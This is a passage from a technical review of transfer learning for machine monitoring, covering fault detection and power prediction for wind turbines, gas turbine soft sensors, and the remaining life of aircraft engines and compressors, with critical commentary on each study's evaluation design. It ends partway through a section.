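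It is surprising that a borrowed model beat one trained on a year of the turbine's own data. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the year may have contained too little weather like that of the test month, and that the borrowed models benefited from tuning on the weeks just before that month. If so, some of the gain comes from recent data and not from the source turbine. They did not reset the threshold of the target's own model on those weeks, which would have separated the two effects. They also did not train a model on only the target's one to three months of data. Negative transfer is defined by comparison with such a model, so the study cannot rule it out.

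The labels, which came mainly from the turbine's log of operating modes, are a more serious problem. Readings logged as normal operation were labelled normal if the power and wind speed were plausible, while service, downtime and reduced-power running were labelled anomalous. A model therefore scores better for detecting that a turbine is out of service, which the control system already records. If a bearing slowly overheats while the turbine runs normally, its readings are labelled normal, and a correct alarm counts as a false one.

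All the transfers were also between turbines of one type on one farm. Black and colleagues call this a strongly homogeneous population, in which machines differ only in their location, operating state and manufacturing defects. The results are little evidence of how well a model would work on another farm.

Roelofs and colleagues advise caution in retraining the whole autoencoder because it could overfit, learning accidental features of the small tuning set. They also attribute the fine-tuning result in Zgraggen and colleagues' 2021 study to overfitting. Zgraggen and colleagues give a milder account. Their fine-tuned network nearly matched the best method, and its main drawbacks were that it lost what it had learned from the source and that its results varied between runs.

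### Why more source turbines did not help

Models trained on several turbines did worse on both farms, although Roelofs and colleagues had expected them to generalise better, as Vieira and colleagues found when they added bearings to a training set. In the preprint, Roelofs and colleagues suggested that the cause was overfitting, since turbines on one farm produce nearly the same data and the network would train on it many times. The learning curves in the journal version showed no sign of overfitting, and the researchers proposed that the models were not sensitive enough to anomalies.

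That explanation fits farm B, where recall fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. On farm A, however, recall rose slightly and precision fell by 9 to 12 points, so the model raised more false alarms but did not become less sensitive. The size of the network may have contributed, but the researchers did not test this. They used the same architecture for nine turbines as for one, so the network had to reproduce nine slightly different versions of normal behaviour. The operating-mode labels may also have influenced the result, because the researchers used them to choose the threshold.

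### Three real faults

Roelofs and colleagues also tested transferred models on three recorded faults, after fine-tuning the models' decoders on one or two months of data from the target turbines. Every model detected all three faults.

In the first case, problems in the rotor brake and hydraulic system made several signals change abruptly in December 2022. The transferred models easily detected these changes, although their anomaly scores were lower than those of the turbine's own model.

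In the second, a problem in the converter's cooling system caused a slow drift until technicians fixed it on 7 October 2022. Both transferred models detected the drift weeks before the repair, but later than the turbine's own model did. The one tuned on two months of the target turbine's data detected it a week later than the one tuned on a single month.

The third case was a gearbox failure on farm B, where the first anomalies appeared on 28 February 2023. The transferred models flagged some of them on 1 March, after which the score briefly returned to normal. The turbine then often ran at reduced power before technicians replaced the gearbox.

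The slow drift is the most relevant case for maintenance planning, because early warning is most useful when damage develops gradually, and transferring the model shortened the warning time in that case. Three detections out of three are also compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, by the zero-failure formula. Because the researchers selected these turbines for their faults, the cases don't show how often the models would raise alarms on healthy turbines.

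### Translating one turbine's data into another's

In *Fault Detection in New Wind Turbines with Limited Data*, Jonas and Meyer (2025) translate the new turbine's readings into what a turbine with ample data would have recorded in the same state, then run that turbine's model on the translated readings. The methods described so far instead adjust the model to suit the new turbine.

They use CycleGAN, a method first developed for images, which can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. It trains two translators, one in each direction. Each has a critic, a network that learns to tell translated data from real data, and each translator learns to produce output that its critic cannot tell from real data. With this training alone, a translator could turn data from a storm into data from a calm night, as long as the result looked realistic. CycleGAN therefore also translates each sample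 back and penalises any difference from the original. It doesn't need matching pairs of samples, so it suits turbines on different farms that never experience the same weather at the same time.

Jonas and Meyer studied seven turbines from seven farms, all from one manufacturer but with rated powers from 800 to 3,050 kilowatts. Each sample covered 12 hours of wind speed, rotor speed, power and two component temperatures. They chose their settings using one target turbine and then excluded it as a target, which left six targets and 28 source–target pairs.

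The researchers had no fault labels, so they measured how closely each method agreed with an autoencoder trained on about two years of the target turbine's data. Their F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight, is 100% when a method flags exactly the same samples as that autoencoder. The table gives the average F1 score of an autoencoder trained only on the target's limited data, and the average change when the researchers also used a source turbine.

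| Target data | Own limited data alone | Change with fine-tuning (points) | Change with translation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 84% | −9.8 | −5.2 |
| 6 weeks | 69% | +7.2 | +8.2 |
| 1 month | 64% | +4.7 | +10.3 |
| 3 weeks | 58% | +8.9 | +15.0 |
| 2 weeks | 51% | +9.3 | +16.8 |
| 1 week | 34% | +10.8 | +15.2 |

This study does include the comparison needed to detect negative transfer. Translation made the result worse for 8 of the 28 pairs with one month of data, and for 18 with two months. Jonas and Meyer suggest that adaptation loses some information, and that this loss matters more once the target has enough data of its own. They had also tuned their settings for one month of data.

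The averages depend heavily on one turbine. With a month of data, its own model scored only 24.7%, and translation added between 29 and 65 points, depending on the source turbine. Without that turbine, translation loses its advantage at a month of data, with an average gain of 4.0 points against 4.1 for fine-tuning. With two weeks of data, translation still gains more, at 14.6 points against 11.2 for fine-tuning.

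The usefulness of a given amount of data also varied. One turbine's own model scored 73.6% with two weeks of data but 65.3% with a month. This turbine was the target in all four pairs that translation harmed at two weeks. An operator could not have known this in advance, because calculating the score requires a model trained on the full history. Jonas and Meyer acknowledge that it is still unclear which method to choose for a new turbine.

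Their measure of success has the same limitation as that of Zgraggen and colleagues. It scores agreement with the target's own model, so when that model misses a fault, a transferred model scores lower for catching the fault than for missing it too. High agreement shows that the transferred model reproduces the alarms of the target's own model, including its mistakes.

### How a translation could hide a fault

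A translator learns from healthy data, and its critic rewards output that resembles data from the healthy source turbine. The translator may therefore turn a damaged turbine's readings into healthy-looking ones, in which the source model would detect no fault. Jonas and Meyer themselves warn that the mapping might "repair" anomalies.

Translating the sample back does not fully prevent this. Jonas and Meyer give the example of one translator that turns full power into zero power and a second that turns zero power back into full power. The round trip returns the original, and each step looks realistic, but the translated state is wrong. To rule this out, they added two penalties that require idle turbines to stay idle in translation and turbines at rated power to stay at rated power.

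Jonas and Meyer also created artificial anomalies during training by copying each sample and setting one group of signals, such as power, to zero for 40% to 100% of the 12 hours. The translators had to preserve these corrupted samples on the round trip. They found this step critical to performance, while adding samples with randomly rescaled signals did not help.

A signal that drops to zero is more like a failed sensor than a component that gradually gets a few degrees too hot. The test data included stoppages and other incidents, so the agreement scores show that translation preserved many large anomalies. Because the incident logs did not identify faults, the scores cannot establish whether translation also preserves a small temperature rise.

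The usual check during training could not reveal the problem either. Jonas and Meyer stopped training when the source model's reconstruction error on translated healthy data stopped falling. They point out that a translator would do very well on this check if it turned every input into the same healthy sample. An operator could test for the problem by adding a known temperature rise to healthy target readings and measuring how much of it remains after translation.

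### A task that transfers well

Some classifiers perform almost as well on turbines they were not trained on. In *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Data Quality Control in Wind Turbines*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), who work for the turbine manufacturer Mingyang, trained models to recognise vibration recordings spoiled by sensor failures, shutdowns or bad recording settings. They used 57,643 labelled recordings from 14 turbines on 12 farms, and reduced each recording to seven numbers, including its overall strength and measures of how evenly its energy was spread across frequencies.

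Without any adaptation (zero-shot transfer), seven types of classifier were 99.1% to 99.5% accurate on 4,152 recordings from three turbines on three other farms. The best classifier was wrong about 23 times. The reported rates imply that always giving the more common answer would have been right about 77% of the time. On random splits of the recordings from the original turbines, accuracy was 98.8% to 99.3%, so accuracy did not visibly drop on the new turbines.

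Detecting spoiled recordings is easier than detecting faults because a spoiled recording looks much the same on any turbine. The signal's overall strength alone gave 97.9% accuracy on the random splits. Signals from healthy turbines differ much less from one another than a valid signal differs from a broken one. A developing bearing fault, however, can change the signal by about as much as healthy turbines differ from one another.

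The three new turbines were also similar to the training turbines: they came from the same manufacturer and used sensor brands already represented in training. Accuracy can also be high despite frequent errors in the rarer class. When Li and colleagues trained and tested within each sensor brand, the average accuracy for one brand was 98.3%, but its false positive rate was 29%.

Still, this result is useful to an operator moving a fault model between turbines. A failed sensor can set off a false alarm on any turbine, and a screening step that needs no local data can start removing those readings on the first day.

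### Tests with more confirmed faults

There is less published evidence for moving fault detectors between turbines than the number of papers suggests. Roelofs and colleagues cite a paper on deep transfer learning by Simani, Farsoni and Castaldi (2023) as showing that a small amount of data is enough for an accurate normal behaviour model. The journal *Energies* retracted that paper in November 2023, so its reported gains in early detection should not count as evidence.

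Larger fault tests are possible. *SCADA-free wind turbine drivetrain health monitoring using a physics-informed multivariate autoencoder* (Jamil, Peeters and Helsen, 2026) used vibration data from an offshore farm with more than 50 turbines, where technicians had confirmed 19 faults. The researchers added 91 healthy cases. They attempted no transfer and trained on healthy data from the monitored machines, noting that machines from the same manufacturer behave differently from one another.

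Their models detected all 19 faults. The reported balanced accuracy of 97%, the average of the success rates on faulty and healthy cases, implies false alarms in five or six of the 91 healthy cases. With an optimised threshold, the models raised only one false alarm but missed one fault. Even with 19 out of 19 detected, the true miss rate could be as high as 15%. Existing monitoring methods had first found these faults, so the test doesn't show whether the models can detect faults those methods overlooked. But unlike any of the transfer studies, it reports both missed faults and false alarms on confirmed cases.

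*CARE to Compare* (2024) provides public data that could be used for a similar test of transfer. The data cover 36 turbines on three farms, with 44 labelled periods leading up to faults and 51 periods of normal behaviour. Its scoring method rewards early detection and penalises false alarms. If the faults were independent, a transferred model that caught all 44 would have a miss rate of at most 6.6%, with 95% confidence. However, transfer between farms could be tested on only three held-out farms, one at a time.

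## Wind power prediction across turbines, farms and regions

A meter records each turbine's output, so researchers can compare a transferred model's power predictions with what the target actually produced, without deciding which readings were faulty.

### One power curve, two uses

A turbine starts to produce power at its cut-in wind speed. Output then climbs steeply, because the energy in the wind grows with the cube of its speed. Once the wind reaches the rated speed, the control system holds output at its maximum, and at the cut-out speed it stops the rotor to avoid damage. Manufacturers supply a nominal curve of power against wind speed, but turbines in service deviate from it. The International Electrotechnical Commission therefore recommends measuring the curve by sorting a turbine's readings into narrow wind-speed bins and averaging the power in each bin.

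Forecasting applies the curve to the predicted wind speed, while performance monitoring applies it to the wind speed the turbine has just measured.

Monitoring a turbine with a power curve fitted to another turbine depends on the target's wind sensor. Between the cut-in and rated speeds, a sensor that reads 5% high makes the curve predict about 16% too much power (1.05³ ≈ 1.16), so a healthy turbine appears to produce about 14% less than it should. A forecast that uses wind data from a weather service avoids this problem, but it must account for stoppages and curtailment (when the operator deliberately limits output), which a healthy turbine's power curve doesn't include.

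### Choosing source turbines on one farm

Chokhachian and colleagues wanted a power curve for turbines that have not been built yet, and used the 66 turbines of one onshore farm to represent them. In their leave-one-unit-out test, they fitted models to 2017 data from 65 turbines and predicted the power of the remaining one, first in 2017 and then in 2018. The models received that turbine's weather measurements but none of its power readings.

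Their method used only the seven turbines most similar to the target. For each weather variable, they measured the difference between two turbines as the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If one turbine records wind speeds below 7 m/s for 50% of the year and another for 42%, the gap at that speed is 0.08. For terrain, they took the differences in slope, ruggedness and the height of nearby ridges. They weighted each variable by how strongly it affected predicted power, which gave wind speed 78% of the total weight, temperature 5% and the three terrain measures 17%. They then fitted a separate model to each of the seven turbines and averaged the predictions.

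The table gives root-mean-square errors for 2018, on a scale where 100 is the top of the power range. The last two columns come from a second test on seven turbines more than 2.2 km from the rest of the farm.

| Type of model | All 65 other turbines | Seven nearest | Seven most similar | Distant group: seven nearest | Distant group: seven most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 4.03 | 3.57 | 3.50 | 4.99 | 4.55 |
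| Boosted trees | 4.09 | 3.87 | 3.56 | 5.00 | 4.54 |
| Gaussian process | 4.04 | 3.66 | 3.58 | 4.94 | 4.54 |

Pooling all the turbines gave the largest errors, probably because the turbines produced different amounts of power under the same recorded conditions. Suppose turbine A produces 45 units of power when its sensor reads 8 m/s and turbine B produces 55. A pooled model predicts 50 and is wrong by 5 on both, while a model fitted to turbines like B correctly predicts 55 for B. If the turbines had differed only by covariate shift, more data should not have hurt a flexible model, because every reading would have described the same relationship between conditions and power.

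Similarity in weather may work as a guide because it reflects some of these differences in response. All 66 turbines share the same regional weather, so if one records lower wind speeds all year, it may be sheltered or in the wakes of other turbines, or its sensor may read low. Each of these can also change how recorded wind relates to power. Between two farms, climate alone could cause the same difference in wind speed, so a close match would be weaker evidence that the turbines respond alike.

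Most of the neural network's improvement came from using seven turbines instead of 65, and choosing them by similarity instead of distance added little. But for the boosted trees, choosing by similarity accounted for more than half of the improvement.

In the distant group, using the seven nearest turbines gave errors 10% to 13% higher than the best similarity-based model, which had an error of 4.49. The distance and similarity rules had only 5 of 49 selections in common in this group. Even turbines close together may meet quite different wind, for example if one is on a ridge and the other is in the valley below.

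These results may overstate the method's accuracy. Chokhachian and colleagues chose the similarity measure and the number of source turbines using the same 66 turbines for which they reported errors. The wind readings came from sensors mounted on the turbines, which an unbuilt farm would not have. The comparison also has no model fitted to the target's own power readings, so it cannot detect negative transfer.

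### Terrain, and a conflicting result

In *Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process for Building Terrain-Incorporating Wind Power Curves*, the same team (Chokhachian, Joseph and Ding, 2026) tested another approach on this farm, using all the source turbines but giving more weight to those on similar terrain. A Gaussian process predicts an unknown value from known ones, relying most on those recorded under similar conditions. The team measured how similar two readings were by multiplying the similarity of their weather by the similarity of their terrain, so a reading taken in identical weather on very different terrain counts for little.

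Adding terrain to the inputs of ordinary models made their predictions worse. On the distant group, error rose from 3.63 to 4.01 for the boosted trees and from 3.62 to 4.29 for a neural network. Each turbine's terrain values never change, so a flexible model can use them to identify individual turbines, much as the fault classifiers identified individual bearings. Only the Gaussian process, with an error of 3.40, clearly benefited from terrain.

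These figures are hard to reconcile with the previous table. Ordinary models fitted to all 59 remaining turbines scored about 3.6 on the distant group, while the best model based on seven similar turbines scored 4.49 there. The experiments used different inputs and may have used different test years, so the scores are not directly comparable. But the similarity study included no pooled models in its distant test, so its finding that pooling hurts was shown only for turbines with close neighbours in the training data.

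The terrain model can also help with performance monitoring. Turbine 54 produced 18.9% less than the average of the other turbines in the same weather. The model attributed 5.6 percentage points of the shortfall to terrain, leaving about 13.2% that might justify an inspection. Adjusting for terrain reversed the assessment of ten other turbines. Three that had seemed to underperform were producing well for their sites, and seven that had seemed healthy were producing less than expected for theirs. Nobody confirmed these assessments by inspection, and the remaining shortfall may reflect wakes or sensor errors as well as real inefficiency.

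### Uncertainty for a turbine without data

An operator also needs to know how far a new turbine might depart from its predicted curve. Suppose the turbines on a farm produce an average of 60% of their rated power at one wind speed. Their long-run averages have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and single readings from each turbine have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around that turbine's average.

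A model that treats all turbines as identical has a total spread of √(4² + 5²) = 6.4 points, all of it counted as noise. That gives a reasonable range for one reading on a new turbine. But averaging many readings reduces only the noise, not the lasting difference between turbines. For the average of 400 independent readings on a new turbine, this model would give a standard deviation of about 0.3 points around 60, when the real figure is still 4. It would therefore classify an ordinary turbine producing 56 as a serious underperformer.

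A hierarchical model avoids this by estimating the two kinds of variation separately. It gives each turbine its own parameters and assumes that they come from a common distribution, which it estimates at the same time. The fewer readings a turbine has, the closer its estimated parameters stay to those of the other turbines. For a turbine with no readings, the model uses the common distribution, so the forecast's uncertainty still includes the 4 points. If the model had been fitted to only 20 turbines, uncertainty about their average would raise that figure to about 4.1.

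Brealy, Bull and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-turbine Modelling of Wind-Farm Power using Multi-task Learning*, built several models of power output for a farm of about 80 turbines, using 250 readings from each of about 20 turbines spread across the site. One model treated all the turbines as identical (complete pooling), and another drew each turbine's parameters from a common distribution (partial pooling). A third made the parameters depend on the turbine's position. A turbine on the western edge meets undisturbed wind from the west but is in its neighbours' wakes when the wind is from the east. The reverse is true on the eastern edge. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each turbine's readings.

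Complete pooling did much worse than the others. The position-based model did best on nearly every turbine, including those it had not been fitted to. Compared with partial pooling, it improved normalised squared error by about 2.3% on average and the total log-likelihood of each turbine's test readings by about 60. If each test set had 250 readings, that log-likelihood gain means the model gave the actual power about 1.27 times the probability density per reading that partial pooling did. It also did better than models fitted to individual turbines, but each of those was fitted to only 250 readings, while a year of SCADA data contains about 50,000.

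The model's uncertainty estimates are realistic only if position explains the lasting differences between turbines. It calculates each turbine's parameters exactly from its coordinates, so it doesn't allow for neighbours that differ because of wear or a miscalibrated sensor. In the example above, the model would remove the part of the 4 points that position explains and treat the rest as noise. The coordinates also have no meaning on another farm.

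The terrain-based Gaussian process's predictions become more uncertain when a new site's terrain differs from that of all the known sites. On unseen turbines in 2017, its average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 2.74, compared with 3.20 for a Gaussian process without terrain. This means it assigned, on average, about 1.6 times as much probability density to each actual power reading.

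### From one farm to another

Early results for transfers between farms were discouraging. Li, Sun and colleagues (2022), cited by Chokhachian and colleagues, found that models transferred well only between farms less than 50 km apart, within 0.2 degrees of latitude and on fairly flat land. Hammer and Barber (2022) found that being closer did not reliably help, and that predictions could even get worse between neighbouring sites. Arrieta-Prieto and Schell (2024) concluded that similar turbine layout mattered as well as similar location.

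More recent work trains one model on many farms. *UniWind* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 24 farms, 22 of them in the Chinese provinces of Anhui, Shandong and Shanxi and two in Britain. The model forecasts a farm's output for each quarter-hour of a delivery day that starts 24 hours after the forecast. Its errors are much larger than those in the single-farm studies, partly because it uses forecast wind instead of measured wind and also has to predict stoppages.

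### How UniWind divides the problem

UniWind first estimates how much power the weather would allow, then how much the farm will actually deliver. The first part relies on a curve that all the farms share:

1. It adjusts the forecast wind speed for air density, multiplying it by the cube root of the density divided by 1.225 kg/m³.
2. It stretches or compresses the result to suit the site. A small network sets the amount from the farm's latitude, longitude and capacity, and a higher wind speed can never become a lower one.
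3. It applies the shared curve, which rises from zero to one, and multiplies by the farm's capacity.

Training pushes this curve above the recorded power, so that it approximates what the farm could have produced if nothing had held it back.

The second part estimates the probabilities that the farm is in each of three states. It compares the farm's power over the last 24 hours with the curve, giving more weight to times when the weather resembled the forecast. In a shutdown, output is zero. Under curtailment, it cannot exceed a cap that the model estimates. In regular operation, it is a fraction of the curve.

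Suppose the curve allows 80 MW on a 100 MW farm. The model assigns a 10% probability to a shutdown, 20% to curtailment to 50 MW, and 70% to regular operation at 90% of the curve, which is 72 MW. Its forecast is 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.7 × 72 = 60.4 MW.

This division suits both uses of a power curve, forecasting and performance monitoring. A forecast needs both parts. Monitoring would compare metered output with the first part's prediction alone, because the second part would learn to predict the effects of a lasting fault and so hide it. Xu and colleagues tested only forecasting. They had no operating records, so they trained the second part on labels from simple rules. Those rules classed 34% of readings in Shandong as shutdowns, but some of these may be times when the predicted wind never arrived.

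### Errors on unseen farms and in unseen regions

Xu and colleagues tested three versions of UniWind: one trained on the target farm, one on 20 other farms that included some in the same region, and one only on farms in other regions. The last two are zero-shot transfers, although the model still receives the target's power readings from the previous day. The table shows the average absolute error in megawatts, with the percentage of the farm's capacity in brackets.

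| Target farm | Capacity (MW) | Trained on the target | Unseen farm | Unseen region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong A | 147.75 | 11.96 (8.1%) | 14.43 (9.8%) | 20.15 (13.6%) |
| Shanxi A | 95 | 10.28 (10.8%) | 12.43 (13.1%) | 13.88 (14.6%) |
| Anhui A | 149 | 12.26 (8.2%) | 15.05 (10.1%) | 22.17 (14.9%) |
| Penmanshiel, Scotland | 28.7 | 6.04 (21.0%) | 6.56 (22.9%) | 6.96 (24.3%) |

On the three Chinese farms, the error rose by 21% to 23% when the target farm was left out of training. Part of that rise occurred because the zero-shot models used only the five weather variables available in Britain, while the models trained on the Chinese targets used 20. At Penmanshiel, where the models used the same five variables with and without the target in training, the error rose by only 9%.

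Removing the region's other farms from the training data raised the error by a further 40% in Shandong and 47% in Anhui, but only 12% in Shanxi. The models for unseen regions were still trained on 16 or 17 farms, compared with 20 before, so the increase probably comes mainly from the lack of nearby farms. At Penmanshiel the error rose by 6%, but the only other British farm in the data was Kelmarsh, in central England, so little regional data was removed.

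Penmanshiel had the smallest increases in error from transfer but by far the largest errors relative to capacity. A transferred model can add little error and still forecast poorly if the model trained on the target was already poor.

The paper also gives errors for the other 20 farms, but only for the target-training and unseen-region cases. Across all 24 farms, moving to an unseen region raised the error by 8% to 106%, with a median of about 50%. The two smallest increases were in Shanxi, and the largest was at a farm in Anhui, where the error rose from 3.60 to 7.43 MW.

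Whether such losses are acceptable depends on how well a local model, trained on the target farm's own data, would do. When the target farm was left out of UniWind's training data, UniWind had a lower error than any competing local model on Shandong A and Penmanshiel, but the best competing local model was better on the other two farms. When the target's whole region was left out, the best competing local model was better on all four. Those local models had between 8 months and 3 years of training data. Xu and colleagues did not test how UniWind compares when the target has only a few weeks of data, as a new farm would.

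Each test covered only the last two months of a farm's record, so the results are weak evidence for other seasons. *Multi-site Learning for Forecasting Day-Ahead Wind-Power Production for Onshore Wind Farms* (2026) tests unseen British farms more rigorously, comparing a full year of forecasts from October 2024 with the grid operator's. However, it filters out readings with almost no output in strong wind, which are the cases UniWind's second part is designed to predict, so percentage errors from the two studies would not be comparable.

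### Pretrained forecasters

Other researchers train on far more sites, hoping that the variety will help the model work at any new one. *Tyan-WP* was trained on simulated weather and power data from 126,565 American sites. It forecasts the next four hours of power from the last 16 hours of power and weather measurements, without using a weather forecast. Its developers compared it with 11 general time-series models trained on many kinds of data.

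On 127 American sites left out of training, Tyan-WP's average absolute error was 19.9% below that of the best general model. On ten of those sites, it also beat models trained on a year of the site's own data by 13.3%. But the developers picked the 127 sites at random from the same simulated data set as the training sites. That data set averages about one site for every 64 km² of the mainland United States, so most of the 127 probably had close neighbours in the training data. The same simulator also produced the power values for both groups.

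The advantage almost disappeared on real turbines. On the six turbines at Kelmarsh, Tyan-WP's average absolute error was 0.217 MW, about 0.5% lower than the 0.218 MW of the two best general models. Its root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 3.2% lower. Tyan-WP also had more information than ten of the 11 general models, which received past power but no weather measurements. The test did not include a model trained on Kelmarsh's own earlier data, so it cannot show whether an operator with a few years of records would gain anything from using Tyan-WP.

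Tyan-WP sends each stretch of data to two of six specialised subnetworks. Replacing these with a single network raised the error by about 0.6% on the American sites and 21% at Kelmarsh. As with per-window normalisation on the milling machines, tests on source data gave almost no indication of what would matter on the target.

General models have also done poorly in other tests. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) applied several to wind, solar and electricity demand without further training. Normalised errors ranged from 7.7% to over 14%, which the paper describes as far too high for grid operation. In the UniWind comparison, two general models, Chronos-2 and Moirai, were given weather forecasts and trained on the source farms. In unseen regions, the better of the two still had an average absolute error 9% to 35% above UniWind's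 on the four farms in the table above, but on 6 of the other 20 farms, one of the two had a lower error than UniWind. WindFM, a model pretrained on wind power, usually did worse than both, but it had no forecast of the next day's weather.

Some of these models may have been trained on data from the test turbines. The Kelmarsh and Penmanshiel records are public, and developers of general models collect public time series in bulk. *Tyan-WP* reports no check for this. The oldest general models cannot have been trained on all the 2024 readings in its British test, but they could have been trained on earlier years from the same turbines. UniWind's British test readings date from early 2021 and were public before either Chronos-2 or Moirai was released.

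Any overlap between the test data and the general models' training data would have helped those models, so it cannot explain UniWind's lead, though it might explain why Tyan-WP's lead was so small. Developers can rule out overlap by testing on readings recorded after a model's release.

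## Gas turbines, aircraft compressors and gas wells

Pooling data from many wind turbines sometimes made predictions for a new one worse, and the accuracy lost in transfer varied widely from one target to the next. Fleets of gas turbines, aircraft engines and wells show both effects. Some of these machines also wear out several times faster than others, a difficulty that hardly arises in predicting wind power.

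### A network that hides which turbine it is reading

*A Novel Method for Designing Transferable Soft Sensors and Its Application* (Shahabadi Farahani, Nadali and colleagues, 2020) uses SCADA data from a power plant with five Siemens gas turbines of the same class. A soft sensor is a model that estimates one quantity from other measurements, so it can be used where an instrument is broken or was never installed. The soft sensor in this paper estimates a turbine's power output from its fuel flow, the outside temperature and humidity, and the angle of the vanes that control how much air enters the machine.

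They adapted it to each new turbine by adversarial training, a form of domain adaptation that uses three networks:

1. A feature extractor turns the four readings into 60 internal features.
2. A regression network estimates power from those features. It learns only from the source turbine, because the researchers treated the target's power as unknown.
3. A discriminator receives features from both turbines and guesses which turbine each set came from.

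The discriminator learns to guess better, while the extractor learns to make it guess worse. The extractor minimises

power error on the source − λ × discriminator error,

where λ sets how much weight the second aim gets. In practice, the training procedure reverses the sign of the discriminator's error signal before passing it back to the extractor. If training succeeds, the discriminator can no longer tell the turbines apart, and the regression network receives similar features from both. The soft sensor then runs without the discriminator.

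The table gives mean squared errors on the target turbine.

| Target | One source turbine | One source, adapted | Four source turbines | Four sources, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.0262 | 0.0219 | 0.0144 | 0.0136 |
| Unit 2 | 0.0061 | 0.0022 | 0.0111 | 0.0071 |
| Unit 3 | 0.0235 | 0.0116 | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| Unit 4 | 0.0112 | 0.0031 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
| Unit 5 | 0.0314 | 0.0062 | 0.0038 | 0.0018 |
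| Average | 0.0197 | 0.0090 | 0.0067 | 0.0049 |

Without adaptation, the single-source models had an average error of 0.0032 on their own turbines, so moving them raised the error about sixfold. Adaptation lowered the error in all ten comparisons. But four source turbines without adaptation did better on average than one with it. (The paper's text says that using four sources reduced the unadapted error about fivefold, but its tables give a factor of 2.9.)

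The exception is Unit 2, whose error nearly doubled when the source data came from four turbines instead of one, perhaps because the single source closely resembled it. Pooling source data did similar harm at the wind farm studied by Chokhachian and colleagues. The gas-turbine study includes no model trained on the target's own power readings, so it has no baseline for detecting negative transfer.

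Aligning features helped here, although in theory it can also raise the target error. The turbines stood on one site in the same weather, and the researchers attribute the differences between such machines to maintenance, measurement settings and mechanical behaviour. If the target's fuel meter reads 5% high, for example, its fuel readings are shifted relative to the source's, and an extractor that makes the two sets indistinguishable has to remove the shift. If the target instead produces 5% more power from the same fuel, the inputs look identical and alignment corrects nothing. If the target burns more fuel because it runs at higher load, alignment removes a real difference and can make the estimate worse. Turbines at one plant may share the load evenly enough to avoid this last problem.

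A change of season on a single machine is an easier case. In *DANNTe*, Strazzera, Gori and Veneri (2022) trained a soft sensor on winter data from a prototype gas turbine at Baker Hughes and used it in summer. Its mean squared error in summer was 0.051 without adaptation and 0.023 with an adversarial method that also used the order of the readings. A model trained on measured target values from both seasons reached 0.018, so adaptation closed about 85% of the gap. The best value of λ was 1.5, but they describe no way to find it without the summer target values. They planned to move the sensor to a customer's machine next, which would add differences in how the machines operate.

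Adversarial training can also be combined with a little data from the new unit. *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026) used adversarial training to predict how severely a rotating drill sticks and slips in wells left out of the training data. The adversarial model beat an ordinary one on all three test wells, and retraining on the first 10% of each well's labelled data improved both models.

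Often nobody can check a model's predictions on most of a fleet. Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, had operating data from 57 gas turbines but measurements of nitrogen oxide emissions from only one, so their model's actual errors on the other 56 are unknown. The main operating readings varied 1.4 to 2.1 times as widely on those 56 as on the measured turbine. The model's estimated standard deviation averaged 0.33 on the measured turbine and 0.82 on the others. The share of predictions classed as highly trustworthy was 99% on the measured turbine and 45% on the others.

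### One engine or the whole family

*Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) describes adversarial methods as among the most effective for predicting the remaining life of jet engines. However, *A Framework for an ML-Based Predictive Turbofan Engine Health Model* (2025) surveyed 62 papers on forecasting the health of gas turbine engines and found that 82% used simulated data.

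That study, by researchers at Virginia Tech and Rolls-Royce, used records from several hundred airliner engines in three families, covering up to 20 years. The models predicted the temperature of the gas inside the turbine during take-off, which rises as an engine wears. An overhaul changes this temperature abruptly, and engines also move between aircraft, routes and airlines. The researchers therefore split each engine's record at its major overhauls.

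One study compared models fitted to a single engine with one model for each engine family. The family model was trained on the first segment of every engine's data and tested on the later segments. Its average error was 3 to 5 °C, compared with 4 to 6 °C for single-engine models trained on individual segments, but it needed 45 to 300 times as much data. Its main benefit was that its errors varied less from engine to engine. Linear regression did about as well as a neural network, as Chesterman and colleagues found for wind turbines.

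The family model was fitted to the first segment from every engine, so the test included no unfamiliar engines. The test shows that one model can serve a whole family after overhauls, which would save maintenance work, but not that the model would work on an engine it was not fitted to.

The errors are also smaller than an operator should expect in a forecast. The researchers fitted a smooth trend to each engine's temperatures, including those in the test data, and subtracted it. The models predicted what remained, and the researchers added the trend back. An operator wants to forecast the slow rise in temperature because it is the sign of wear, but here the researchers took that rise from the same measurements they used to test the models. An error of 5 °C therefore describes how well the models predict short-term variation around a known trend.

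### Compressors that wear out at different speeds

Zhang and colleagues predicted the remaining life of compressors that supply pressurised air to aircraft cabins and anti-icing systems. Their records, from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, cover each compressor from installation to removal.

The researchers measured wear by surge margin, the distance between the compressor's operating point and the point where airflow becomes unstable. The margin shrinks as blades erode and dirt builds up, but it also changes with speed, altitude and throttle. These swings are about as large as the whole decline over thousands of flight hours, so the researchers kept only readings taken at high speed and averaged them over many flights. Compressors in different positions on an aircraft start with different margins, so they gave the model two ratios instead of the raw value: the current margin and the margin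 lost since installation, each divided by hours flown.

The model also needed to know how far through its life a compressor was. Supplying the hours flown directly would have offered a shortcut. If the training compressors lasted about 6,600 hours, the model could subtract the hours flown from 6,600 and ignore the wear. Zhang and colleagues instead gave the time as a position on a kind of clock face,

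sin(2πt/T) and cos(2πt/T),

where t is the hours flown and T is the time the clock takes to go round once. A second pair of values came from a faster clock.

This works only if T matches the compressor's lifespan. With T set to 6,600 hours, the clock is halfway round after 3,300 hours. That is half the life of a compressor that lasts 6,600 hours, but only 29% of the life of one that lasts 11,300. After 6,600 hours the clock starts again, so it shows the same position at 7,600 hours as at 1,000. Zhang and colleagues call this lifecycle-scale mismatch. Aligning the features of old and new compressors would not remove it, because the error is in the unit of time.

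The paper's mention of a three- to fourfold range in service lives is a general remark about real fleets. The five compressors with published lifetimes lasted between about 6,300 and 11,300 hours, less than a twofold range, and even that was enough to degrade the model's forecasts.

### Estimating a lifetime from early wear

Their solution gives each compressor its own clock, using only data available early in its service:

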